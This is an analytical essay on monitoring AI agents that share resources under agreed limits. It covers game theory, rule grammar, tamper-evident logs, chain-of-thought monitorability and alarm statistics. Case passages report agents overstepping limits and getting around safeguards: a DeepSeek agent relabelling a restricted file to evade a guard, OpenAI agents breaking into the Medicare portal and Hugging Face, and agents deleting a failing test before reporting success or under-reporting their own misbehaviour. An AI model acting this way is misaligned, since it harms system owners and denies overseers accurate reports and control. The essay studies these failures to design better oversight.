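# Monitoring and graduated response to deviation in multi-agent AI coordination regimes

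## Coordination regimes, their constraints, and what counts as a deviation

AI agents are software systems, today usually built on a large language model, that act on somebody's behalf. They buy and sell, write code, book computing time and send one another requests. When agents with different owners draw on the same resource or work in the same market, each may do better by taking a little more than is good for the rest. The owners can deal with this by agreeing to limits. Somebody then has to notice when a party breaks the limits, which is called monitoring, and somebody has to decide how to respond. A graduated response starts mild and grows more severe only if the deviation continues.

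A coordination regime consists of a set of participants, the constraints they have agreed to, a way of monitoring them, and a schedule of responses to deviation. A constraint is a rule about what a participant must, may or must not do under stated conditions. A deviation is conduct that departs from an agreed constraint, whatever its cause, so the word does not imply blame. The monitor is whoever or whatever gathers the evidence. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes something very similar as a "governance graph", which sets out who can act, what overseers can see, which actions carry a penalty, and how overseers record and review evidence. The aim is to make following the rules an agent's best option, so that good conduct no longer depends on the agent's training alone.

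### Twenty agents on one cluster

Suppose twenty agents, each belonging to a different company, share a computing cluster with a capacity of 1,000 units of work an hour. Each agrees to schedule 50 units an hour. The cluster's meter records each agent's draw, which is the work the machines actually do for it, but not the work it scheduled. Because jobs run longer or shorter than planned, the draw varies around the schedule with a standard deviation of 10 units. If the draw is normally distributed, an agent that keeps to the agreement and schedules 50 units will still draw 60 or more in about one hour out of six.

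An agent that schedules 60 gains 10, in whatever unit the companies use to value finished work. The extra load delays the other nineteen agents' jobs, so they lose 30 between them, or about 1.6 each. The agent gains the same 10 from overscheduling whatever the others do. If the losses add up, an agent loses 19 × 30/19 = 30 when the other nineteen all overschedule. Each agent therefore overschedules and ends up at 10 − 30 = −20, whereas restraint would have left everyone at 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with twenty players.

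Companies that share the cluster for a single hour have no way out of it. Companies that share it for months do, because each can make its conduct in the next hour depend on what the others did in this one. Take the bluntest arrangement available, which game theorists call a grim trigger: everyone schedules 50 until somebody schedules 60, and from the next hour on everyone schedules 60 for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next hour relative to the present one. (It is low if the agent is impatient or if the arrangement may soon end.) Overscheduling then brings 10 now and −20 in every later hour, which is worth

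10 − 20δ/(1 − δ).

That is negative once δ exceeds 1/3. Agents that deal with one another every hour will usually have a δ close to 1, so the threat is much larger than it needs to be. If all agents overscheduled for a single hour and then returned to 50, the deviator would lose 20δ, which outweighs the gain of 10 when δ exceeds 1/2.

The calculation shows only that restraint is possible. Permanent overscheduling by everyone is also stable, because no single agent gains by stopping. If the companies know in advance which hour is the last, nobody holds back in that hour, so nobody has anything to lose in the hour before it, and so on back to the start. The threatened punishment would also fall on the nineteen participants who kept to the agreement. The most serious problem is that the calculation assumes everyone learns of a deviation at once and without error. Among twenty honest agents with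 independent draws, the chance that at least one draws 60 or more in a given hour is about 97 per cent. A grim trigger that fired on such a reading would probably end the arrangement on the first morning.

### Blocking a deviation or attaching a cost to it

There are two ways to make a constraint effective. Regimentation makes deviation impossible, for example by blocking the action, while enforcement leaves deviation possible but attaches consequences to it.

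*On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, is an early work in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies interacting programs. It examines how a designer could choose rules in advance so that programs by different authors could share a space without interfering with each other. Its leading example is traffic laws for mobile robots. In the paper's model, a social law removes some of the actions open to an agent in a given state, and the law is useful if every agent can still reach its goals with the actions that remain. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is, in general, computationally hard (NP-complete). They also assumed that agents obey the law, so their model has no need for monitoring.

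Electronic institutions dropped that assumption. Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and their colleagues in Barcelona developed them from the late 1990s, using a fish auction as the model. Software intermediaries between the agents pass on only the messages that the rules permit at that point, so a bid made out of turn never arrives and needs no punishment. By contrast, in the normative multi-agent systems that Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and others helped shape in the 2000s, agents can decide whether to follow a norm, and the system responds to what they decide. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, worry that the people now building language-model agents will unknowingly redo much of this work.

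Regimentation is hard to apply to the cluster. If the operator cut each agent off at 50 units of draw, it would interrupt a fully compliant agent in about half of all hours, because the draw exceeds the schedule about as often as it falls short. Blocking at the schedule would avoid these interruptions, but the scheduling software runs on twenty companies' own machines, and the operator would need control over all of them.

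A block is also only as reliable as the information it uses. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) offers some evidence from an experiment that compared written rules with software guards on the same task. An agent working for organisation Alpha holds a restricted file. It can pass the job to a specialist inside Alpha or to a better one at a second organisation, Beta, but the file may not go to Beta without approval or an authorised clean-up. The experimenter cut the payoff of the inside route in stages from 10 to 2 while the outside route stayed at 10, and ran 384 episodes under each of six arrangements. With no rule, agents sent the file to Beta improperly in 46 episodes. With a detailed written rule and no blocking, they never attempted an improper transfer. A guard that checked each transfer against the file's original restriction also let no violations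 through, though it stopped attempts in 51 episodes. A second guard, which checked the file's current label, let through 22 violations, all in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file could reset the label.

Two of these arrangements had no completed violations, one because the agents kept to the rule and the other because a guard stopped those that would have broken it. An operator who counts only completed violations can't tell these cases apart until the guard fails. I don't read the result as showing that good instructions make guards unnecessary, and neither does Abdullah X. One model made all the decisions in each episode, the workflow was highly structured, and the main study used none of the strongest current models. Even if the episodes were independent, which is a generous assumption, zero violations in 384 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 per cent, so an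 agent that makes a thousand such decisions a day could still break the rule eight times.

### Writing the constraint down

Enforcement needs a rule precise enough to check conduct against. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) splits such rules into five components. Later users added a sixth, the object, and the acronym became ABDICO. The grammar applies to the cluster as follows.

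| Component | What it fixes | The cluster rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | who the rule binds | each of the twenty agents, and the company that owns it |
| Object | what the action applies to | more than 50 units of work |
| Deontic | must, may or must not | must not |
| Aim | the action | schedule |
| Condition | when and where | on the shared cluster, in any clock hour |
| Or else | the consequence | the operator applies the first response in the agreed schedule |

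Crawford and Ostrom used the components to separate kinds of statement that ordinary speech does not distinguish. A statement with no "or else" is a norm. A statement that also lacks a deontic is a shared strategy, which only describes what everybody does. An "or else" also needs further rules that assign the jobs of monitoring and responding. The cluster rule is incomplete until the companies have agreed who will do each job.

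Filling in the table shows the gaps in the rule. If the condition were only "per hour", an agent could schedule 50 units in the last ten minutes of one hour and 50 more in the first ten minutes of the next, and both the agent and the neighbours who objected could claim to be right. The attribute also doesn't specify whether the limit covers a helper program that the agent hires.

The wording of a rule can affect how often agents violate it. In Abdullah X's experiment, a brief version of the file rule reduced violations only from 46 to 27. Another version, which stated among other things that ordinary changes to a file do not lift the restriction on it, reduced them to zero. A third version, which added the file's original permission record, ended with 7, so more text was not always better. In a separate experiment on a shared resource, telling agents the numerical value of a cap changed how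 much they requested, although the software applied the same cap either way. Writing "50" into the cluster rule may therefore change agents' behaviour before anyone enforces it.

### How an agent comes to deviate

Suppose the operator has established that an agent scheduled 60 units when the limit was 50. The agent may have done so deliberately to gain the extra 10. It may have malfunctioned, for example if a job timed out, the software resubmitted it, and both copies ran. It may have misread an ambiguous rule and taken the limit as an average over the day. Or it may have gradually come to treat the rule less strictly, so that "must not exceed 50" became "aim for about 50" and then one preference among others.

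An agent can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, without its total ever going over the limit. For example, it might schedule exactly 50 units but run them all in the first five minutes, when everyone else needs the machines. Strictly, that is a deviation only if the agreement also covers bursts. In one of Abdullah X's transcripts, a DeepSeek model similarly recognised that the current policy blocked the more valuable outside route, relabelled the file to make the visible permission lenient, and then sent it out. Nobody had told it to look for loopholes. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations under that guard and a Mistral model for the other four, while the two remaining models had none. Abdullah X declines to infer deception or a stable trait from this, which seems right because the evidence comes from only one workflow.

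Gradual drift takes an unfamiliar form in language-model agents. A conventional program stores a limit as a number in its code, but a language-model agent often stores it as a sentence in its working text, and it or another agent may later summarise, paraphrase or drop that sentence. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the result constraint drift, in which a safety-critical constraint loses its operational force during a task. They define a constraint as having that force when it is present at the moment of action, is tied to the authority under which the agent acts, can be checked against what the action does, and can be reconstructed afterwards.

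Li and colleagues list five places where a constraint can be lost. In memory, "do not delete outside auth" (one folder of a program) can turn into "clean up irrelevant files". In delegation, permission to inspect can widen into permission to edit. Messages between agents can leak sensitive material, and a log can record an action without any evidence that somebody authorised it. Finally, an agent under pressure to succeed can come to treat the rule as one consideration among others, and delete a failing test before reporting success. The original rule may have been sound in these cases, so Li and colleagues separate them from reward hacking and specification gaming, where the fault lies in the objective or in a proxy for it.

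Their paper mainly argues a position, and the measurements from other work are narrower. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines handoffs between agents and describes how an unresolved condition can stay in the shared account but stop being treated as a prerequisite. For example, the words "subject to approval" may remain while the next agent proceeds without approval. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that negotiate over long runs, found that behaviour drifted visibly while the wording of the negotiators' private reasoning barely changed. A monitor that checked this reasoning for changes in wording would have found little evidence of the drift.

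Exact rules seem to hold better than loose ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four instructions about the form of its answers late in a long coding session. When told to answer without preamble, the model wrote replies 13.8 times as long as in a comparison condition with filler text. When told to answer in one sentence, it drifted onto the topic of the session. It showed no drift when told to reply with a single yes or no, or with one exact string of code. These results come from one position in one session and concern formatting, so applying them to resource limits is a guess, though a plausible one. If they do apply, "50 units in any clock hour" should hold better than "a fair share". However, an exact rule is also easier to satisfy to the letter while defeating its purpose.

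Li and colleagues propose moving the rule out of the agent's memory and into a governance layer. This layer would hold each constraint as a signed record with a scope, a version and an expiry date, and would check every critical action against the current record before allowing it. This is another case of regimentation, and its guarantee holds only if every critical action passes through the check, which is already not the case in the cluster, and if the check correctly judges what the action will do.

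### Which deviations are faults

After a deviation, the regime has to limit the harm and decide whether anyone deserves a sanction, meaning a penalty imposed because of the deviation. The harm has to be limited whatever the cause. An agent stuck in a loop takes as much from its neighbours as one that cheats, and the operator may have to quarantine it. The cause does matter when deciding on a sanction, because a sanction works by changing what somebody chooses to do next time.

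Deliberate breach is plainly a fault. Defeating a rule's purpose should also count as one if the agreement states that purpose or the participant has already been warned about the practice; otherwise, the sensible response is to amend the rule. The drafters are responsible for a reasonable misreading until they clarify the text, after which the participant is responsible. When an agent malfunctions or drifts, fault depends on the conduct of the company, which chose to deploy the agent, could have tested it, and could have restated the limit at every handoff. The company is at fault if it did not take reasonable care, or if it learned of the problem and carried on.

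There are serious arguments for sanctioning every overrun alike, whatever its cause. Causes are hard to prove. If malfunction is an excuse, cheats will claim it, and language-model agents can produce a fluent justification afterwards for almost anything. A company that pays regardless of cause has a reason to prevent every kind of deviation, but also a reason to schedule 40 units instead of 50, which wastes the cluster, and to keep quiet about its own bugs. A workable compromise is to make every participant pay for the harm its overruns cause, here 30 for an hour at 60 units, and to reserve warnings, restrictions and exclusion for overruns that are its fault.

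### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental internal model, without the full safeguards of its public products, on research questions, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate statistics from the national health insurance scheme.

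When the Medicare web portal refused an OpenAI agent certain information, the agent chose to "scale the fence", as Australia's Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company identified the episode in August, in a review that followed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September.

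Three separate boundaries applied to the agent. The first was OpenAI's: its models "are supposed to answer these questions using publicly published statistics", according to the statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). This wording leaves open whether the model had been instructed to do so or its developers had merely assumed it would. The second was the access controls set by Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, which were an attempt at regimentation that failed. The third was Australian law, which prohibits computer intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that a government taskforce was to consider whether an offence had occurred. OpenAI and Services Australia had not agreed on any of these constraints between them, so in the strict sense there was no coordination regime, and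 therefore no agreed monitor or response.

The same review included a case where the boundary was uncertain. OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear whether that information should have been accessible, and that the answer depends on the Victorian agency's policies. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the point where an agent exceeds the authority given to it is the "delegated-autonomy boundary". He said a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against.

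The closest fit for this deviation is an agent that pursued the letter of its task, finding the number, against the purpose of its developers. On OpenAI's own account, in News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had difficulty getting the information, examined technical details and source code, and then took the unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July intrusion in similar terms, as models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the breach was accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. That may well be true of the company, but the agent's actions do not resemble an accident such as a job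 that runs twice by mistake. Misreading could explain the first step, since an error message can mean a fault as easily as a prohibition, but it hardly explains running commands on somebody else's server. Drift would require a record showing that the limit governed the agent's conduct early on and later ceased to. On the test of reasonable care, the company is at fault because it gave a capable model a hard question and a route to live government systems without the safeguards it used elsewhere.

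Arora thinks the monitoring system should have treated a denial followed by another attempt as a red flag. That pattern is useful for deciding where to look, but it is not an adequate definition of deviation. In Abdullah X's experiment, the guard that checked the original restriction blocked an agent in 51 episodes, and in 44 of them the agent then tried something else and finished the job properly. Under the guard that trusted the label, 8 of 32 blocked episodes ended in a violation. A useful agent should respond to a refusal by looking for another permitted way to do the task. For example, it would have been acceptable for the agent to go from the Medicare portal to a published spreadsheet.

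## What a monitor can observe, and how intrusive it is

The cluster's meter records how much work the machines did for each agent, but the rule limits how much an agent schedules. Most monitors have a similar gap between what they observe and what the rule covers. The companies can narrow it by opening more of each agent to inspection, but this also exposes more of the owner's business.

How much a monitor can inspect depends on who governs the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, "federated" systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs all the agents can read everything about them. The cluster is federated, so each company can read everything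 about its own agent but learns about the other nineteen agents only what the agreement provides for.

### From the shared queue to the owner's files

The rows below run from the least to the most intrusive evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outcomes, such as queue times | overscheduling by many agents at once | small overruns, and who is responsible | almost nothing |
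| Metered actions (each agent's hourly draw) | a persistent overrun by one agent | timing within the hour, and the cause | an hour's delay; rivals learn when a company is busy |
| Logs of tool calls (each job submitted, with its time and declared size) | bursts and duplicate submissions | false declarations, and work outside the logged tools | storage; rivals learn what kind of work a company does |
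| Messages between agents | a limit that lost its force in a handoff, or a plan to cheat | coded wording and unspoken understandings | exposure of customer data and negotiating positions |
| Written reasoning | signs that an overrun was deliberate | reasoning that the model never writes out | trade secrets; computing time for a second model to read it |
| Internal activations (the numbers inside a model as it runs) | information that the text leaves out | anything for which nobody has built a detector | access to the model itself; specialist labour |
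| The owner's own records (instructions, test results, incident reports) | whether the company knew | whatever the staff never wrote down | the widest exposure of all; often weeks of delay |

Queue times take no extra effort to collect because everyone already experiences them, but they are imprecise. The combined demand of twenty honest agents varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of about 45 units (10 × √20). An extra 10 units from one agent would be hard to notice within that variation, but 200 extra units from all twenty would be obvious immediately. On the agent's own meter, the same 10 units are one standard deviation.

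The more intrusive sources mostly help to explain why an agent overran. If the job log shows the same job twice, eleven seconds apart, the likely cause is a malfunction, and the owner's incident reports may show that the company had known about the bug for a month. An operator who charges for harm regardless of cause needs only the meter and the job log, and needs the other sources only when deciding whether somebody was at fault.

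Outsiders also learn what an owner's records show only if the owner checks them and reports the findings. In the Medicare case, the Australian agency learned of the intrusion nearly twelve weeks after it happened.

### When the observations cannot settle the question

Early research on norms for software agents usually assumed a monitor that observed everything. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped that assumption and defined what a limited monitor can establish. A run, r, is one complete course of events, and a norm is the set of runs that the rule permits. A monitor assigns to each run a set m(r), which contains all the runs that the observations leave open. There are then three possible verdicts:

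- violation, if every run in m(r) breaks the norm;
- compliance, if every run in m(r) keeps to it;
- "indifference", if m(r) contains some runs that break the norm and some that keep to it.

A monitor is sound for a norm if it reports a violation only when one has occurred, and complete if it reports every violation that occurs. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sufficient if it has both properties. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that never reports anything is sound.

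Suppose the cluster agreement also forbids an agent from running more than 10 units in any five minutes. One agent spreads its 50 units evenly over the hour, and another runs all 50 in the first five minutes. If the meter reports only hourly totals, both agents' readings have the same distribution, so m(r) contains both courses of action. The two agents will trigger the alarm equally often wherever the operator sets it, so the operator needs a meter that reports over shorter intervals to tell them apart.

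Violations of the basic limit of 50 units an hour are easier to detect. Any draw could come from an agent that scheduled 50 or from one that scheduled 60, so the verdict for every hour is indifference. But high draws are more common at 60, and a statistical test over many hours can use that difference.

Two monitors that are insufficient separately can be sufficient together, because each rules out runs that the other leaves open. Suppose the cluster occupies two halls, each with its own meter, and ignore the random variation. A reading of 30 in either hall alone is compatible with full compliance, but two such readings together prove a total of 60. In the formal account, the combined monitor keeps only the runs compatible with both readings. The halls therefore have to share their readings, because the operator would learn nothing more from two verdicts of "indifference". Pooling also requires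 each meter to be right about what it rules out, since one faulty meter can eliminate the run that actually happened.

### Replacing the rule with one the monitor can check

When better equipment is too expensive or participants refuse it, another option is to change the rule, as Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) proposed in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*. Their monitor can answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each moment. They look for a weaker rule that meets two conditions: the monitor can always tell whether it has been broken, and anyone who breaks it has also broken the original rule. The best such rule misses the fewest violations of the original.

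In their example, a road has a speed limit of 60 miles an hour and a camera that can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. The enforceable rule is therefore that drivers must not exceed 70 in front of the camera. A driver going 70 avoids a fine, but no one who keeps to 60 is fined. The method gives participants the benefit of the doubt by limiting prohibitions to conduct the monitor can be certain about and by counting an obligation as met if the participant might have met it.

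On the cluster, the companies could try to stop an agent from scheduling one burst of 50 units just before the hour and another just after it by limiting any sixty consecutive minutes to 50 units. If the meter still reports only clock-hour totals, and again ignoring random variation, a total above 50 certainly breaks the new rule. But if no total exceeds 50, the agent may have complied by spreading its work evenly within each hour. The best rule the companies can check with this meter is therefore the old limit of 50 in any clock hour, which the two bursts don't break, so they would go unpunished.

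The operator can handle random variation in the same way if it has a known bound. If a draw never exceeded the schedule by more than 30 units, the operator could enforce "do not draw more than 80". Honest agents would never break that rule, so there would be no false positives, but an agent that scheduled 60 every hour would break it in only about 2 per cent of hours, or roughly once in two days.

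Alechina and colleagues showed that finding the best approximation can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the rules, but this hardly matters with one limit and one meter. Incentives are a bigger problem, because an agent that knows which rule the monitor checks can plan around it, and a published limit of 80 gives everyone a reason to move towards 80. The companies should keep the original limit in the agreement so that other evidence can still establish a breach.

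### Logs that the owner cannot quietly rewrite

A log of submitted jobs would settle many questions that the meter leaves open, but the company under suspicion keeps that log. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a system built for this situation, in which computers have different owners who must hold one another to a protocol.

Each computer, or node, logs every message it sends or receives. It also computes for each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

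h<sub>k</sub> = H(h<sub>k−1</sub> ‖ s<sub>k</sub> ‖ t<sub>k</sub> ‖ H(c<sub>k</sub>)).

Here H is the hash function, s<sub>k</sub> is the entry's sequence number, t<sub>k</sub> its type and c<sub>k</sub> its content, and ‖ means the items are joined end to end. Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The sender of a message signs its latest fingerprint and attaches it. The receiver returns a signed fingerprint with its acknowledgement, so each holds evidence of what the other has logged.

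Other participants, acting as witnesses, collect a node's signed fingerprints, demand the stretch of log between them, and check that a single chain contains them all. This catches a node that keeps different logs for different participants. In a toy protocol from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with 10 units of a resource lends 8 to one client and 5 to another at the same time. Each client sees a proper reply, so only a comparison of the two exchanges reveals the fault. Finally, the witnesses replay the logged inputs through a reference copy of the node's software and compare the outputs with the log.

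PeerReview distinguishes exposure, which requires proof of misbehaviour, from suspicion, which follows when a node fails to answer a challenge. Correct nodes never expose another correct node. They may suspect one temporarily, but it can clear itself by answering. A node that permanently ignores messages remains under suspicion. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty node involved. That node may be an accomplice that passed on the effects rather than the node that first broke the protocol.

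These guarantees rest on six assumptions. The software must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Messages between correct nodes must eventually arrive. The hash function must be secure, each node must have one identity and a signature that others cannot forge, and the witnesses must have the reference copy. Each node and its witnesses must include at least one correct node. If this last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still accuses no correct node. If the cluster companies expect at most five of the twenty agents to be faulty, five witnesses per agent would be enough, because when the watched agent is faulty, at most four of its witnesses could be too.

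The scheme fits language-model agents badly because their outputs usually involve random sampling, and a replay would require each company to hand its model to competitors. However, Haeberlen and colleagues also allow auditors to check the log directly against a written rule, without a replay. On the cluster, the operator could sign a receipt for every job submitted, and the witnesses could add up the declared sizes and compare the total with 50.

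Even then, a log by itself cannot show whether an agent's reports are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Other nodes cannot detect the false report without a second source. An agent could likewise declare a job of 50 units while expecting it to take 60, and the log would prove only what it declared. PeerReview also detects faults after they have affected somebody, and it guarantees detection "eventually", with no time limit, so it is a poor sole defence against irreversible harm.

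It also adds a lot of network traffic and processing. In a test on an email network, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second. File servers with two witnesses each fell to about a third of their normal throughput, because every server was also replaying the work of two others. When requests came in short bursts and the servers put off auditing until quiet periods, they recovered almost all of the lost throughput, but detection came slightly later.

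### How far to trust written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought, the text a language model writes before it answers or acts, sometimes shows why the agent scheduled 60 units, which a job log does not. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for relying on this text. The model must need to write out its reasoning, the text must be readable, it must reflect the computation that took place, the monitor must catch harmful conduct expressed in it, and reading it must reveal more than watching actions alone.

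The newest models meet these conditions less well than their predecessors. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that the model can do many more tasks without any written reasoning than its predecessors could. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful Claude models. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and informative. These findings come mainly from the developers' private evaluations, which outsiders can't easily replicate, but a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in its own product.

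Reading an agent's reasoning still has some value. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running. That claim is plausible, but nobody can test it now.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can fail even on tasks hard enough that the model needs its written reasoning to do them. The experiments used models of at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the scoring method would give a perfect score to a model that named every factor as influential. Similarly, an agent that mentioned every possible motive would give the cluster operator little information about which ones it acted on.

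A model's internal activations sometimes contain information that its text lacks. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied how models reason about security vulnerabilities and found evidence in the activations that the models represented the relevant information. A monitor that read the text did no better than always guessing the more common answer, even when given the reference answer. In a companion study, by contrast, a monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, while seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Access to activations therefore does not guarantee a better verdict. The three models also had openly published weights, which a company guarding its own model would not offer.

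The cluster operator is unlikely to get even the raw text. Developers often withhold it because competitors could train on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. They may offer a summary instead. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues of how well summaries and full traces help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. Their usefulness depended substantially on how much of the prompt the reader could see and how capable the reader was. A detection rate measured with full access is therefore a poor guide to what an operator could detect from a summary without the prompt.

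If an agent writes that it will exceed the limit because nobody checks before noon, that is strong evidence of intent, but the absence of such statements is only weak evidence of innocence. In the study of negotiating coding agents in the previous section, behaviour drifted while the wording of the reasoning barely changed. Sanctions based on what agents write could make clean reasoning even weaker evidence. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in training pushes a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour, and a company that expects fines for incriminating sentences has a strong incentive to train its models not to write them.

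Asking agents to report themselves has worked even worse so far. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour as it happened. When using the tools was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases that warranted it, and they never reported severe ones, even under more pressure to use the tools. They also tended to choose the monitor they perceived as least strict, which is a good reason not to let participants choose their own monitors.

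### What monitoring costs to run

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call soon becomes impractical. Even if a company is willing to pay for the storage, other firms may hold parts of the record and refuse to share them.

The best-known figure for real-time checking comes from Anthropic's classifiers, programs that examine a model's output for policy violations. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the classifiers' computing overhead from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the small share that the light check flags. If a similar overhead applied to the whole cluster, 23 per cent would take 230 units an hour, more than four participants' shares, to police overruns of 10 units. One per cent would take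 10 units. However, anything the light check passes never reaches the heavier one, and a classifier built to find forbidden content may perform quite differently when checking for breaches of resource limits.

Sampling is another way to reduce the computing that monitoring needs. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend borrowing it from network security, where monitors may log one packet of data in every 1,000. It works best for prolonged deviations. At that rate, a random sample has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one packet from activity that takes 5,000 packets, but only a one in 1,000 chance of including a single forbidden message. Monitoring also takes people's time, because they have to review the alarms. Security analysts already face thousands of alarms a day, many of them false, and miss critical ones.

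### Proving compliance while revealing less

A monitor can verify messages without reading all of their contents. PeerReview substitutes a hash for any part of a message that the check doesn't use. Participants can also commit to a large body of data, such as a disk image, with one short fingerprint and later reveal only the pieces in dispute. The email test replayed one day of real traffic from 25 users. Haeberlen and colleagues audited the storage network but not the encryption and mail-handling software, so the witnesses could, without reading anyone's mail, check that nodes delivered data.

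The same methods would suit the cluster. Each company could openly log the time and declared size of every job, but only a hash of the job's content. Rivals would still learn when the company was busy. In a dispute, the company could reveal the content and use the hash to show that it was the original.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide even the sizes. It is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, and one common form proves that a hidden number lies within a given range. The cryptocurrency Monero uses such proofs to conceal payment amounts. A company could in principle prove that its declared jobs total no more than 50 units without disclosing the size of any job. But the proof would apply only to the declared sizes, so an agent that understated its jobs would pass.

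Another option is trusted hardware, which can certify which program a machine is running. The companies could agree on a scheduler with the limit of 50 built in and have each machine certify that it runs an unmodified copy. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that this requires special hardware features, a trusted operating-system kernel and a body to certify both. Certification also wouldn't stop an agent from submitting jobs outside the scheduler, so the operator would have to refuse any job that did not come from a certified scheduler.

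## Thresholds, false alarms and delay in detecting deviation

Whatever logs and proofs the companies agree on, the operator still needs the meter because an agent on the cluster can understate the size of its jobs. The meter's readings vary from hour to hour, so the operator has to choose how high a reading must be to trigger an alarm. If the threshold is too low, honest agents will trigger false positives, and if it is too high, overruns will go undetected.

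### Alarms on the hourly meter

Suppose the operator sets the alarm at a draw of 70. That is one standard deviation above the average draw of an agent scheduling 60, so the alarm catches such an agent in about 16 per cent of hours. It is two standard deviations above the average for an honest agent, so an honest agent sets it off in 2.3 per cent of hours. Twenty honest agents produce 480 hourly readings a day, which means about 11 false alarms a day.

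The chance that an agent behind an alarm is innocent depends on how common deviation is, as well as on the 2.3 per cent false-alarm rate. If one agent in twenty is overscheduling, it produces an average of 0.16 alarms an hour, while the nineteen honest agents together produce 0.43. Only about 27 per cent of alarms are then correct. If agents overschedule in just one hour in a thousand, fewer than 1 per cent are correct. A regime that successfully deters deviation therefore lowers the share of its alarms that are correct.

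Raising the alarm threshold to 80 cuts false alarms among twenty honest agents to about 0.65 a day, but the alarm then rarely catches the overscheduler. Averaging readings works much better. The mean of sixteen independent readings has a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 10, so a threshold of 55 for the mean is two standard deviations from both 50 and 60. This alarm catches about 98 per cent of agents that schedule 60 throughout. Twenty honest agents set it off about 0.7 times a day, and if one of the twenty is deviating, 69 per cent of alarms are correct.

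The operator now waits sixteen hours for each result, and short overruns become hard to detect. A single hour at 60 raises the sixteen-hour mean by only 0.6 units, which increases the chance of an alarm from 2.3 to 4 per cent. The hourly alarm would have detected the same overrun 16 per cent of the time.

### Tests that update with each reading

Waiting for all sixteen readings is wasteful when the first six already point clearly one way. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing, lets the operator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each reading, the operator works out how much more likely the readings so far would be if the agent scheduled 60 than if it scheduled 50. With these figures, a reading of x adds (x − 55)/10 to the logarithm of that ratio. If α is the tolerable chance of a false alarm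 and β the tolerable chance of a miss, the test ends with a verdict of deviation when the logarithm reaches

log[(1 − β)/α],

and with a verdict of compliance when it falls to log[β/(1 − α)].

Setting both α and β to 2.3 per cent matches the error rates of the sixteen-hour average. The operator can skip the division by ten, keep a running total of x − 55, and stop when the total rises above 38 or falls below −38. On average this takes eight or nine hours. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average when one of the two hypotheses is true. The result means less when neither is true. If an agent schedules 55, for example, the test runs for about nineteen hours and is equally likely to favour either hypothesis.

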